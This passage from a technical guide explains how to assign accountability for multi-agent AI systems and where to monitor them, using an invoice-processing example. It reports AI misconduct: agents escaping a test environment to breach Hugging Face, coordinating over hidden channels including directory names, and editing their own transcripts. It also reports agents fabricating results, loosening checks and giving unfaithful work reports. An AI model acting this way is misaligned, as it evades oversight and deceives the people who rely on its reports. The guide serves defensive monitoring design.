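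If the table listed only the five agents, each owner could produce a record showing no fault, and the matter might end there. Because the table includes the last row, the treasurer asks the supplier to return the £3,600 or credit it against the second delivery. The accounts manager then explains to the finance director what happened and changes the process, perhaps by having the supervisor hold an invoice until the corrected copy arrives.

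This harm could fairly be traced to a single cause, the instruction to request a corrected copy and pay anyway. But the fault is in how the instructions fit together, which no worker's owner could have seen. The accounts manager would have to answer for the harm whether it had one cause or several.

The test also exposes a weakness in the table. The accounts manager owns both the run and the check on the payer, so when the manager explains the loss, they are partly explaining their own check. A larger firm would give that check to someone else. In this firm, the internal auditor should review the accounts manager's explanation.

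### Whether an agent can be held accountable

All the names in the table belong to people. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, gives a reason to keep it that way. An institution can trust a human operator partly because the operator knows before acting that misusing authority may mean losing a job or professional standing. An agent has neither to lose, and the consequences fall on the people around it. Engineers can retrain it, restrict it or shut it down, but these measures change the system afterwards and do not deter it when it chooses an action.

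DeBardeleben distinguishes predicting a consequence from having to bear it. In one of his examples, an agent has to rescue a failed physics simulation and could make the job finish by loosening an accuracy check, which would hide a real fault in the physics. A scientist who did this would know they might have to answer for it. An agent might correctly predict that the change will hide the fault and make it anyway, if its set-up rewards finished jobs.

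One reply is that future agents might care about staying in operation or about their reputation, so penalties would work on them. DeBardeleben accepts this in principle. But most deployed systems have no lasting preferences about themselves, and any continuity between model calls usually comes from the software around the model. He also doubts that anyone should want such an agent, since it might resist shutdown or hide its defects to keep its authority.

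Another reply is that sanctions do more than deter, since withdrawing the payer's permission protects the firm whether or not the payer minds. Reid and colleagues describe an experiment, the AI Village, in which the model o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and four agents spent four days looking for it. The operators banned o3 after months of similar fabrications. The ban was effective, but it came after the damage, and nothing suggests that the prospect of a ban made o3 more careful. Banning one model also doesn't warn the next, whereas dismissing an employee warns other staff.

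Being accountable includes explaining what one did, and an agent can produce an explanation on request. Reid and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning may not match what led to its action, though they still consider it among the best evidence available. An investigator should treat the payer's explanation as evidence and get the firm's explanation from the treasurer.

The most persuasive reply is that it is enough to hold organisations liable, as people already do with autopilots and medical devices. DeBardeleben largely agrees, but adds that the threat of liability has to lead to controls before the agent acts, or it will only matter in the inquiry afterwards. He proposes that the process that suggests an action should never be its only approver and auditor.

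His account of a July 2026 incident shows why identifying the agent that acted can be the least informative part of an inquiry. During an internal test at OpenAI, an agent escaped its test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It took roughly 17,600 actions over several days, without a person directing each one. But people at OpenAI had set the task, reduced the model's tendency to refuse such work and relied on containment that failed. Each of those decisions could have had a named approver.

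### Whether this is fair to the owner

The exact sequence that led to the payment for the second delivery was hard to predict, so the accounts manager could object that nobody could have foreseen it. But it was quite predictable that the workers' actions would sometimes combine in ways nobody had planned for. If this happens to one invoice in 10,000, a firm with 400 invoices a day should expect it about once every 25 working days. Dealing with such cases is part of what someone agrees to when they agree to own the run.

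An owner can fairly agree in advance, as part of the job, to explain a loss and organise the repair, but should be blamed only if they neglected something, such as an alert or a permission that should have expired. The firm keeps the savings from using agents, so it should also bear the financial loss.

DeBardeleben's argument about deterrence supports this limit. The prospect of a sanction can make an owner test the system more carefully or restrict it more tightly, but it can't improve a choice the owner never had. Punishing owners for every surprise would also give them a reason to hide faults. He fears the same behavior from an agent that wants to protect its own position.

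The arrangement becomes unfair when the owner lacks the time, information or authority to do the job. If the accounts manager asks for a delivery check and the finance director refuses because of the cost, the register should record the refusal, and the finance director should answer for the next payment of this kind. After the first such payment, an owner can no longer claim to be surprised, because the failure is a known risk and the owner has chosen to leave it in place.

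### What official guidance and law require

Singapore's guidance is the most direct about who answers for agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026 and updated it in May (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). One of the framework's four parts concerns making humans "meaningfully accountable". According to a passage quoted in Hindustan Times' *Agentic AI gets a rules framework*, organisations should define the responsibilities of everyone involved in an agent's life cycle, inside and outside the organisation, and keep human review effective over time. The framework covers third-party agents as well as those a firm builds (Kok, *Singapore's Framework For Agentic AI Systems*, 2026). If the invoice firm rented its payer from a supplier, it would still need to list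 the treasurer in the table, and it would need a contract stating what the supplier must explain and repair.

The framework is guidance and leaves legal liability open. The Business Times' *Singapore unveils new framework to rein in risks of autonomous AI agents* reports that when journalists asked who would be liable for an agent's error, the minister, Josephine Teo, said it was "too early" to decide how to assign liability for the agent itself. She added that consumer protection law still applies and that companies must therefore assign roles internally. The position had changed little by the autumn. In October, the government was relying on existing guidelines during a review (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*). On 4 November, another minister told Parliament that safeguards and standards were still in development (AsiaOne, 2026,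 *Who answers for AI agents?*).

In the United States, NIST's work is also guidance and focuses on identity. In October 2026 it published ten design tenets. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets give each agent its own identity, distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. They also call for human involvement when the stakes rise and for a record of its actions that the agent can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet, and it plans a practice guide with worked examples.

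More human approvals don't necessarily mean more accountability. NIST warns that people may approve requests by reflex. When they do, the log contains a person's name for each action, but that person never really made the decision.

The EU AI Act imposes legal duties on deployers, the organisations that use AI, but the duties relevant here apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Under Article 26, a deployer must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them in that role. It must also monitor the system and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. An amending law has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and assessing individuals' credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus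 on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Paying suppliers' invoices is not among the listed uses, so the invoice firm probably has none of these duties. That could change if it added a worker that decided which individual customers may buy on credit. Even then, Article 26 wouldn't require the full responsibility table, because it requires people to oversee the system but not a separate owner for each worker or an approver for each permission.

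At 4,800 tool calls each working day, this firm would log about 620,000 calls in six months. The firm may want to keep the logs longer than that, whatever the law requires, because its accountants might not discover a payment for goods that never arrived until they close the year.

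## Where to place the monitoring points

The invoice firm paid for a delivery that hadn't arrived because its payment check compared amounts with orders, and no check compared them with deliveries. To find such gaps before they cost money, a builder can follow one invoice through the system. At each point where software could record or check something, the builder asks what a check there would show and what it would miss.

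### Nine places along a run

| Place | What a check there shows | What it misses | Can it block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared permissions | Every tool an agent could use | What the agent does with them | Yes, before the run starts |
| Task assignment | What the supervisor asks a worker to do | Whether the clerk wanted it | Yes |
| Handoff | The values one agent passes to another | A wrong value in the right format | Yes |
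| Worker reasoning | What the model writes before it acts | Anything the model didn't write down | Only if the harness holds the next call |
| Tool call | The tool and its exact arguments | Where the arguments came from, and actions taken without a tool | Yes |
| Tool result | What the tool returned | Whether the call should have happened | Only what the model reads next |
| Shared files | Data and messages that agents leave for each other | Messages in places nobody thought to look | Yes, if every write passes a check |
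| Worker report | The worker's own account | Steps the worker left out or made up | Only the report |
| Final output | What the clerk reads | Anything the supervisor left out | Only the reply |

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) describes monitoring software that can hold a tool call, an outgoing message or a task for another agent until a monitor has decided on it. It can record but not hold tool results, status updates from other agents and most changes to an agent's internal state.

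Even a check that can block prevents harm only under certain conditions, which Ferrando sets out formally. For the invoice firm, they come to this:

1. Every payment goes through the check.
2. The check finishes with one payment before it considers the next. Otherwise two copies of the payer could both find invoice 527 unpaid, and both pay it.
3. The check rejects every unsafe payment.
4. If the check crashes or takes too long, the payment waits.

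The fourth is easy to give up under pressure, because letting payments through while the check is down keeps suppliers happy.

Monitors also need to handle refused attempts carefully. Suppose the payer tries to pay £4,800 for invoice 527, the check refuses, and the payer then tries the correct £1,200. If the monitor treats any violation as permanent, it will refuse the second payment as well. Erasing the refused attempt would avoid this, but would destroy a record that an auditor would want. Ferrando keeps both attempts and completed actions in the log, but bases the next decision only on the completed actions.

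In Ferrando's tests, one monitor checked the order of events, such as whether an approval came before a repair, and another checked the address and text of outgoing reports. The scripted runs contained six unsafe requests and 28 safe ones. Each monitor alone let two unsafe requests through, while the pair stopped all six and blocked no safe request. He designed the runs himself, and no model chose the actions. The tests therefore show that two narrow checks can complement each other, but not how often they would in real work.

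### Declared permissions

Only a check on permissions can find a problem before any agent acts. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well software can do this from the configuration alone. Its 1,187 configurations each pair a task or role with a list of tools, and it compares different methods of flagging the tools that the task doesn't need.

They scored the methods by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged tools that were unnecessary) with recall (the share of unnecessary tools that the method flagged). A perfect score is 1. Flagging every tool scored 0.601, which implies roughly 43% of the tools counted as unnecessary. A scanner with fixed rules scored 0.654. It found 91% of the unnecessary tools, but only about half of its flags were right. The best method, a language model acting as judge, scored 0.695.

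Problems with the data weaken even this modest result. Language models labelled 661 of the configurations, so a high score partly measures agreement between models. One of the six sources always listed the necessary tool first, so a rule that kept the first tool and flagged the rest got a perfect score there without reading the tools' names. Another source counted a tool as unnecessary if the agent hadn't used it in one recorded run, although the agent might need it later. Zhao and colleagues treat only two of the six sources as evidence about the methods, and the labelling models agreed least on those two.

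A builder can still use such a judge to write questions for whoever approves permissions, but should not let it remove tools automatically. With five agents and a one-page permission table, a person can do the whole review by hand.

### Assignments and handoffs

A check on an assignment compares the supervisor's request with the system's existing records. If the matcher drafted an entry for £480 and the supervisor then assigns the payer a payment of £4,800, software can reject the assignment before the payer starts. This comparison won't catch the error if the matcher copied the wrong amount from the reader, so the check should also compare the request with the order.

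A monitor has to receive enough information to make its decision. Ferrando's general rule is that if two sequences of events look identical to a monitor but require different answers, it cannot get both right. He tested the rule on a system that needed approval before sending an incident report. When he removed the incident number from the monitor's input, the monitor allowed a report about one incident to be sent using the approval for another. When the monitor received the reports but not the approvals, it blocked both legitimate reports.

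The invoice firm's payment monitor therefore needs the invoice number with every approval, or an approval for invoice 527 could release the money for invoice 528. It doesn't need every detail of the approval, though. Ferrando's monitor received a true or false for each approval, and other software examined the credential behind it.

### Worker reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, which can show what they intend before they act. During the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's agents wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope", according to SC Media's *Black Hat 2026* (2026). It then reasoned that the task was impossible, that its peers were doing the same and that it should continue. A monitor reading that text as the agent wrote it would have had good reason to raise an alarm.

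An agent's written reasoning may not match what led to its action, so reasoning that looks innocent is poor evidence that nothing is wrong. The firm can use the payer's reasoning to trigger an alert, but should never use it to clear a payment that another check has stopped.

Agents can also falsify the record. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents found ways to "spoof, edit or delete" their own transcripts. The harness should therefore send its records to a store that no agent can write to.

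If a second model monitors the worker's reasoning, it also reads any part of a supplier's email that the worker repeats there. An email that misleads the worker might mislead the monitor too, so the monitor should have no tools except one for raising an alert.

### Tool calls, results and reports

A blocking check is most useful at the tool call, because the call contains the exact recipient and amount and has not yet run. The enforcement point is already there. A tool result comes too late to prevent the call, but it is much better evidence of what happened than the worker's report.

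In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested 13 models with simulated tools for calendars, weather, medical records and shopping, and found that agents' reports of tool results can be unreliable. In 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model, the agent reported a tool's result without having executed any call.

The harness caused much of this. In nearly all cases involving commercial models, the model wrote the tool call and its final answer together, and the harness ended the run before executing the call. One model made tool calls in 61% of runs with this harness and in 93.5% with another interface. The models are also several generations old, so the rates don't apply to a system built now. The failure is still worth testing for, because a supervisor that receives only the final report can't tell an invented result from a real one.

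Checks of the answer alone mostly missed the agents' errors. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% when Gurram compared its answers with a reference text, but 5.6% when he compared the whole run with the tools' actual results. When he changed one detail in an agent's first tool call, such as the city or the patient number, the share of wrong outcomes rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. A panel of three language models that judged the answers detected a rise of only 2.5 percentage points. The panel's job was very hard because the reference texts described each task without giving its correct answer, and a supervisor that reads only "Invoice 527 paid" is in a similar position.

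The invoice firm should therefore compare the payer's report with the bank's confirmation, field by field. A cruder rule can do worse than chance. Gurram tried withholding any answer containing a number that didn't appear in any tool result. For one model, 24% of the withheld answers were wrong, compared with 56% of all its answers, partly because the rule treated list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported figures.

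The final output has the same weakness as a worker's report, and the clerk reads it only after the money has gone. The clerk can still find omissions by counting payments. If the supervisor reports 398 and the bank statement lists 400, two are missing from the report.

### Messages outside the sanctioned channels

All the checks on handoffs rely on agents communicating only where the builder intended. DeBardeleben describes the Hugging Face incident as the escape of one agent, but METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that agents had coordinated the attack over several days on a message board the builder had not sanctioned (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

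*How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, by Shivam, summarises the reports by METR and OpenAI. OpenAI was testing the agents on security tasks and meant each to work alone, but about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

The agents installed software from a shared store. One discovered that it could also upload files there for others to read, and from May the agents used the store to leave notes for each other. SC Media reports that agents running different models on different tasks used the same message board. In early July, OpenAI took the store offline and rebuilt it. By 8 July, the agents were putting messages in directory names.

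One agent on the board even came to act something like a supervisor. METR estimates that it issued hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those posted while the board was active, and agents that received them often delegated further. Nobody had given this agent authority over the others, so no chart of the system would have shown it as a supervisor.

The agents misused their permission to write to a shared store, and no check compared what they wrote there with what the store was for. A scan of file contents would have missed the second board, because the messages were in the directory names. Recording activity would not have been enough either. OpenAI came across the first board and cleared it, but *How did OpenAI's agent swarm hack Hugging Face?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that the company admitted its researchers failed to grasp the wider implications.

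These agents were working on security tests with reduced safeguards, so the incident is weak evidence of how often office agents would do the same. It shows that a builder has to list every place where one agent can write and another can read. The invoice firm has at least two such places that aren't in its design. The matcher drafts ledger entries and also reads the ledger, so today's matcher can leave text for tomorrow's. The correspondent writes to suppliers, and an automatic reply that quotes its letter arrives in the mailbox that the reader opens. Fixed fields in the ledger would close most of the first channel. For the second, software can strip quoted text from replies before the reader opens them.

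### Light and intensive monitoring

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind compare forms of monitoring along five dimensions. Each dimension has a lighter and a more intensive option, and the examples from the invoice firm illustrate the choice.

| Dimension | Lighter option | More intensive option | Example at the invoice firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Check the outcome | Follow the process | Compare the day's payments with the bank statement, or check each step |
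| Observability | Infer progress from side effects | Receive status reports directly | Watch for new ledger entries, or have each harness report every call |
| Transparency | See only inputs and outputs | See reasoning and memory as well | Read the payer's assignments and payments, or its reasoning too |
| Privacy | The worker reveals its data | The worker proves its result without revealing the data | Open the matcher's records, or accept a cryptographic proof |
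| Topology | Watch only the worker one assigned | Rely on signed reports about workers further down | Watch the payer, or receive its report on a worker it uses |

The payer and the correspondent warrant the intensive option on the first two dimensions because their actions are hard to undo. Checking the outcome is probably enough for the matcher's draft entries, since a clerk can delete a bad one.

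Showing the supervisor everything takes fewer resources than keeping some records private, and a firm that runs all its own workers can usually do it. Privacy-preserving techniques matter when another company runs the worker and won't or can't open its records. For example, an outside credit-checking agent could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it had calculated a score correctly without disclosing the customer's accounts.

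Signed reports become necessary when a worker delegates to another company's agent that the firm can't watch. If the payer hired an outside currency service, it would check that service and sign a summary for the supervisor. The signature proves who wrote the summary and that nobody changed it, but not that it's correct. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party certify the intermediate agent's monitoring. An outsider could do that for a payment company, but could hardly do it for a worker that a supervisor started minutes ago.

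### Coverage

A good check is no use for actions that never reach it. Coverage measures how many do:

coverage = consequential actions that pass a check ÷ all consequential actions

To calculate coverage, the share of actions that pass through a check, the firm needs an independent record of all actions, because the check's own log omits any that took another route. If the checks on payments and letters logged 796 actions on a day when the bank statement and the mail server list 800, coverage was 99.5%, and someone has to explain why the other four weren't logged.

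*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) measures the coverage of software that controls agents. It identifies 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, such as a call to a tool on another server, a program the agent starts or a network connection its code opens directly. It compares eight set-ups, from no control to a control in the kernel, the core of the operating system that handles files and connections for every program.

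In theory, a gateway in front of remote tools checks one of the 15 paths, the harness's own checks cover five, and a kernel control could cover 13. Every set-up outside the kernel misses the same five paths, which include tasks left with a scheduler and programs that keep running after the tool call has ended. Most of the products that Toyoda and colleagues classified use set-ups that cover few paths.

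They then replayed 15 fixed actions, seven of which were tool calls, and used a separate sensor in the kernel to record what really happened.

| Control | Tool calls checked | Other actions checked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness checks plus a gateway | 7 of 7 | 0 of 8 | 7 of 15 |
| Kernel control | 0 of 7 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 15 |

The other actions included writing files, starting programs and reading credentials. The two controls missed almost entirely different actions, so together they might have checked 14 of the 15, although Toyoda and colleagues didn't run that combination. Adding a gateway to the harness checks provided more detail about each tool call but didn't cover any more actions. The kernel control could detect which file or address a program used but not what the agent was trying to do, so it could not distinguish a payment of £480 from one of £4,800.

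The 15 measured actions used only four of the 15 paths, and the results for the rest come from analysis. The actions were scripted, with no model involved. Toyoda and colleagues also assume a single agent. They note that a control checks a sub-agent's actions only if the sub-agent uses the same checked route to its tools or inherits the same settings. They didn't test this, so a builder of a supervisor–worker system has to test it for every worker. "Checked" means only that an action went through a control, which may still have made the wrong decision.

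The invoice firm can avoid much of the problem by removing paths that bypass the enforcement point. None of its workers needs to run programs or open its own connections, so the harness shouldn't offer those tools, and the network should block any connection to the bank that doesn't come through the enforcement point. In guardscope's tests, a network block like this stopped both direct connections that the gateway couldn't check. Coding agents are harder to cover because they need to run programs.

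### Choosing places on a limited budget

Recording takes little time or money, but reading the records takes more, so a firm may want to examine only some of them. *AgentSoV* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method that engineers use to decide which machines along a production line should have sensors.

The method divides a run into stages and turns each stage's output into a few numbers, such as how many tool calls failed. From successful runs, it learns what numbers to expect at each stage given the earlier ones. An error then appears as a gap between the expected and actual numbers, both where it occurred and at later stages it affected. Two stages are redundant if the same errors produce the same gaps in both. The method chooses the set S of at most b stages that maximises:

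log det(Σ Iₗ + ηI)

Here Iₗ is a table of numbers measuring how easily each possible error can be distinguished from normal variation in the output of stage l. The sum Σ runs over the chosen stages, b is the budget, and ηI is a tiny term added to keep the calculation stable. The determinant, det, is large only if the stages together reveal every kind of error, so adding a second stage that reveals the same errors as the first increases it little.

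If the reader turns £480 into £4,800, the wrong amount appears in the payment and in the letter to the supplier, so an investigator learns little more from examining both than from examining one. Comparing the reader's report with the payment would show whether the mistake came from the reader or entered later.

Zhang and colleagues tested how often the method identified the step that caused a failure. On Magentic-One, a system with a supervisor and specialist workers, observing 10% of the stages worked as well as observing all of them. But even when observing every stage, the method found the right step in only 39.3% of cases, compared with 13.6% for random guessing. The test had just 54 labelled failures. On BFCL, a set of runs in which a single agent calls tools, the method needed much broader coverage to match its best result of 37.5%, so the 10% figure doesn't carry over to other systems.

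More observation also sometimes made the results worse. In a third set, with five agents, hiding the output of either of two agents improved accuracy. On Magentic-One, hiding the web-browsing worker's output worsened the results most, which suggests that the worker bringing in outside information is a good one to monitor.

This method chooses monitoring points that help explain a failure afterwards. It could well drop the payment call as redundant, because the matcher's draft contains the same wrong amount, but the payment call is the last point where software can stop the payment. The builder should therefore decide where to put the blocking checks first, and use a method like this only to choose which of the remaining records to examine.

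### Warnings during a run

A monitor might also watch a run in progress and raise an alarm when the run seems to be going wrong. Zhao and colleagues tested this by having software predict whether a run would fail after seeing the first quarter, half, three quarters or all of it. They scored the predictions by ROC-AUC, the chance that the software rates a failed run as riskier than a successful one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1.

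On 376 programming runs, the methods' average scores ranged from 0.534 to 0.818, which is weak to fair. On 660 runs in which agents used tools while talking to a user, the averages ranged from 0.541 to 0.645, and no method reached 0.70 at any stage. These averages include the score for the finished run, when a warning is no longer early.

Run length accounts for much of the predictive success on the programming tasks, because failed runs tended to be shorter. After a quarter of the run, a method that used the dependencies between steps scored 0.742, while a flexible model that used only the run's size scored 0.794. An invoice run, however, may end early simply because the invoice was easy. Software monitoring a live run also can't identify the quarter mark, because the run's total length isn't known yet.

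Even with the complete record, the best of the 11 language models in the main comparison identified the decisive step in only 45.2% of 126 failed runs. Newer models tested separately reached 45% to 50%. Zhao and colleagues also planted faults in real runs to create two more sets of examples, but they excluded these results from their evidence because a simple rule could find every fault in one set from marks left by the editing, and nobody had confirmed that the faults in the other were realistic.

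### How many alerts are real

Harmful calls are rare, so even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose that one in 2,000 of the invoice system's 4,800 daily calls is harmful, or 2.4 a day on average, and that two of those 2.4 are among the 800 calls with outside effects. Suppose also that a monitor detects 90% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones.

| Per day | Check all 4,800 calls | Check only the 800 with outside effects |
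|---|---|---|
| Harmful calls detected | 2.16 | 1.8 |
| False alarms | 96 | 16 |
| Total alerts | 98 | 18 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 2% | 10% |
| Harmful calls missed | 0.24 | 0.6 |

Either way, about two alerts a day are real. Checking everything adds 80 alerts a day and finds about one more harmful call every three days. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong in 49 out of 50 alerts will probably stop reading them carefully, and the actual detection rate will then fall below 90%. The narrower check misses about three harmful calls in a five-day week instead of one or two, but some of those are misread emails or bad drafts, which the firm can still catch when they lead to a wrong payment.

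The assumed monitor, with 90% detection and 2% false alarms, would also score higher than anything in CatchBench's early-warning tests, at 0.94 compared with a maximum of 0.818 on the same scale. The comparison is loose because predicting that a run will fail is a different task from recognising a harmful call.

Reducing false alarms helps more than detecting the last few harmful calls. For half the alerts on the 800 calls to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.2%. A language model that flags suspicious-looking payments is unlikely to reach that rate, but a program that compares the amount with the order and the delivery note might, because it raises an alert only when the records disagree.

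The firm should therefore put checks in front of the bank and the mail service that block any call without an exact match, and record the other 4,000 calls without raising an alert for each unusual one. A reviewer can read a small random sample of those records. Every evening, software can compare the day's payments with the bank statement and the day's letters with the mail server's log.

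## What the supervisor checks and when a person decides

The checks in front of the bank and the mail service each examine a single call. After the calls have run, the supervisor must still decide whether to accept what the workers report. Some decisions should go to a person instead of the supervisor.

### Reviewing a finished job

The review of each invoice covers four questions. The easier ones come first, because there's no point in looking up a payment at the bank if the payer's report is about the wrong invoice.

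| Question | What to compare | Who can do it | Example of an error it finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the report match the assignment? | The report and the supervisor's request | Software, if both are forms | The payer reports on invoice 528 instead of 527 |
| Do independent records confirm it? | The report and the bank, ledger or mail server | Software | The payer reports a payment that the bank never made |
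| Did the worker stay within its permissions? | The log of its calls, including refused ones, and its permissions | Software | The payer tried to send £4,800 before it sent £1,200 |
| Does the combined result serve the user's request? | Everything the run did and the clerk's own words | A separate model or a person | The firm paid a supplier that the clerk had told the agents to skip |

The first comparison is only possible if the assignment was specific enough. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent delegate a task only when someone can verify the outcome precisely, and otherwise split the task further until they can. "Keep the supplier happy about invoice 527" is too vague to verify precisely, but software can check "Confirm to the supplier that we paid £1,200 for invoice 527" by comparing the letter with the payment.

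A report can also be missing, late, or in conflict with another report, and each problem needs a different response. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends testing whether a supervisor can distinguish these problems. If the payer's report is late, the supervisor should look up the payment before it assigns the job again, or the firm may pay twice.

The permission check mainly finds failed attempts at forbidden actions, since the enforcement point has already refused them. One refused call may mean nothing, because models sometimes call tools that don't exist. But if the payer tries several amounts for the same invoice, a person should check what it had been reading.

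Designers often leave out the fourth question. Reid and colleagues call this omission a task verification gap, where each agent's work gets checked but nobody compares the system's output with what the user asked for. Suppose the clerk asks for the day's invoices to be processed "except Harlow's, which we're disputing", and the supervisor drops the exception when it writes the assignments. The payer pays Harlow, its report matches its assignment, the bank confirms the payment, and no call breaks a rule. The supervisor is poorly placed to notice the mistake, because it would be checking the work against its own misreading. The harness should save the clerk's original message, and something other than the supervisor should compare it with the list of payments.

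### Why the bank's record is better evidence than the payer's report

Gurram's tests showed that a model can report a tool's result without having called the tool, so the payer's message "Invoice 527 paid, £1,200" doesn't prove that the payment was made. The bank creates its record when it makes the payment, and no agent can edit that record.

| Payer's report | Bank's record | Likely explanation | What to do |
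|---|---|---|---|
| Paid £1,200 | £1,200 to the registered account | The payment worked | Accept the report |
| Paid £1,200 | No payment | The call never ran, or the bank refused it | Mark the invoice unpaid and find the call in the log |
| Payment failed | £1,200 to the registered account | The bank's confirmation got lost | Mark it paid and don't try again |
| Paid £1,200 | £4,800 to the registered account | The call contained the wrong amount | Send it to the treasurer at once |

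Software has to fetch this record directly from the bank. If the payer copies a confirmation into its report, the supervisor is still relying on the payer.

Evidence that the firm owed the money has to come from the order and the delivery note, because the bank's record doesn't prove it. When the firm paid £3,600 for a delivery that hadn't arrived, the bank's record would have matched the payer's report.

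Agents' reports are wrong often enough to justify this work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with logs of the agents' actions and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%). They counted a claim as unfaithful if the log contradicted it or if it went further than the log supported. Some of these claims may therefore have been true by luck, and the 37% is not the share of jobs that failed.

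In a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong when users challenged them, 69% overstated success. In one case, an agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. But the code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run, and the user found out when the same errors came back.

Yang and colleagues also tested two ways of having GPT-6 Astra check 419 of the reports, giving it the report and the preceding log in both. When they asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it scored about 80% on macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful reports. It scored 93% when they had it pick out each claim, compare it with the log and look for the kinds of error they had found earlier. A reviewer therefore needs instructions on what to compare as well as access to the records.

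More capable agents don't necessarily give more candid reports. *CURA* (2026) ran two agents on 361 tasks that involved operating a computer. The stronger one completed 290 tasks, and 80.7% of its claims of success were correct. It never declared a failure, so a supervisor that relied on it to report failures would have missed all 71. The weaker one completed 113 tasks, and only 44.9% of its claims of success were correct, but it admitted failure 142 times.

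If the supervisor stores facts for later runs, it should store the evidence with them. *ElephantBroker* (Lupascu and Lupascu, 2026) describes a memory system that does this. The system gives facts confirmed by a tool more weight than unconfirmed statements, and a supervisor can mark a fact as verified. Its 2,200 tests check that the software works as designed, but they don't measure whether agents make better decisions with it.

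### How much the supervisor should be able to read

The builder can let the supervisor read more than the workers' reports without letting it read everything. If it can read only the reports, it has to trust them. Access to everything would let it check every report, but would also send every email and private record to the agent that directs the others, which is already the most attractive target for attackers in the system.

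| Access | What it lets the supervisor check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reports only | Whether the reports are complete and agree with each other | A false but consistent report gets through |
| Read-only lookup of a few fields | Whether a payment or letter exists, and for how much | Can't explain a discrepancy |
| Full records for a random sample | How the workers handle typical invoices | Misses most isolated errors |
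| Full read access | Any report against any record | Exposes the supervisor to all outside text and private data |
| Separate reviewer with read access | The same, without exposing the supervisor | One more agent to run, and it may share the workers' errors |

Sampling is better at finding recurring errors than isolated ones. Suppose the firm opens the full records of 5% of its invoices, or 20 a day. If one payment is wrong, the chance of catching it is 5%. If the reader misreads one invoice in 100, it makes four errors a day, and the day's sample has about a 19% chance of including at least one. Over ten working days, the chance of catching at least one rises to 87%. By then the firm may have made 40 wrong payments, so sampling can't replace the exact comparison at the bank.

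*Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) describes a system in which two supervising agents plan the work and see only summaries and descriptions of the data, while short-lived workers handle the data itself. A separate monitor applies fixed rules and makes no model calls. It checks for problems such as a sudden change in the number of rows or a jump in missing values, and returns one of five verdicts: continue, warn, pause, abort or retry. The monitor can catch a step that silently drops 95% of the rows, but not a calculation that is plausible but wrong, and Khurana doesn't claim that the system guarantees correct results.

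Khurana decided against merging the monitor with the part that executes the work because the oversight would no longer be independent. Splitting the planning between two agents added coordination but did not measurably improve quality.

For the invoice firm, the read-only "paid" or "not paid" lookup proposed earlier should also return the amount and the date. When an invoice doesn't match, a separate reviewer can then read the email, the order, the delivery note and the bank's record. Like a model that monitors the workers' reasoning, the reviewer doesn't need the power to act, and it shouldn't have that power because a supplier's email could mislead it. It should choose its output from a short list, such as "hold" or "no objection", and "no objection" should never override another check.

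The builder should also write down which agents see raw tool results and which see only summaries. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* treats the way information reaches each agent as part of a system's correctness. A supervisor that compares workers with independent evidence can keep one worker's error from spreading, but if it passes the error to all of them, they will all build on it. Where supervisors report to other supervisors, an inaccurate summary can also lose a correct finding from a lower level.

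### When the checker makes the same mistake

Many builders run the supervisor, the reviewer and the workers on the same model because it's convenient. If that model tends to read a smudged 1 as a 7, the reviewer may well make the same mistake as the worker and confirm the wrong amount.

Using a different model helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

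| Question set | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if they guessed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed on errors more often when they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after controlling for those factors. This suggests that replacing both the worker and its checker with more accurate models would reduce errors, but the two models would share a larger proportion of the errors that remained.

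The 60% applies only when both models are wrong. People often misread it as the chance that a second model will miss an error. Suppose the reader misreads 20 invoices in a month, and a second model also gets ten of them wrong. At 60% agreement, the two models give the same wrong amount for six of those ten, so comparing their answers doesn't reveal these errors. The other 14 show up as disagreements. The comparison therefore finds 70% of the reader's errors in this example, which is useful but well short of independent checking.

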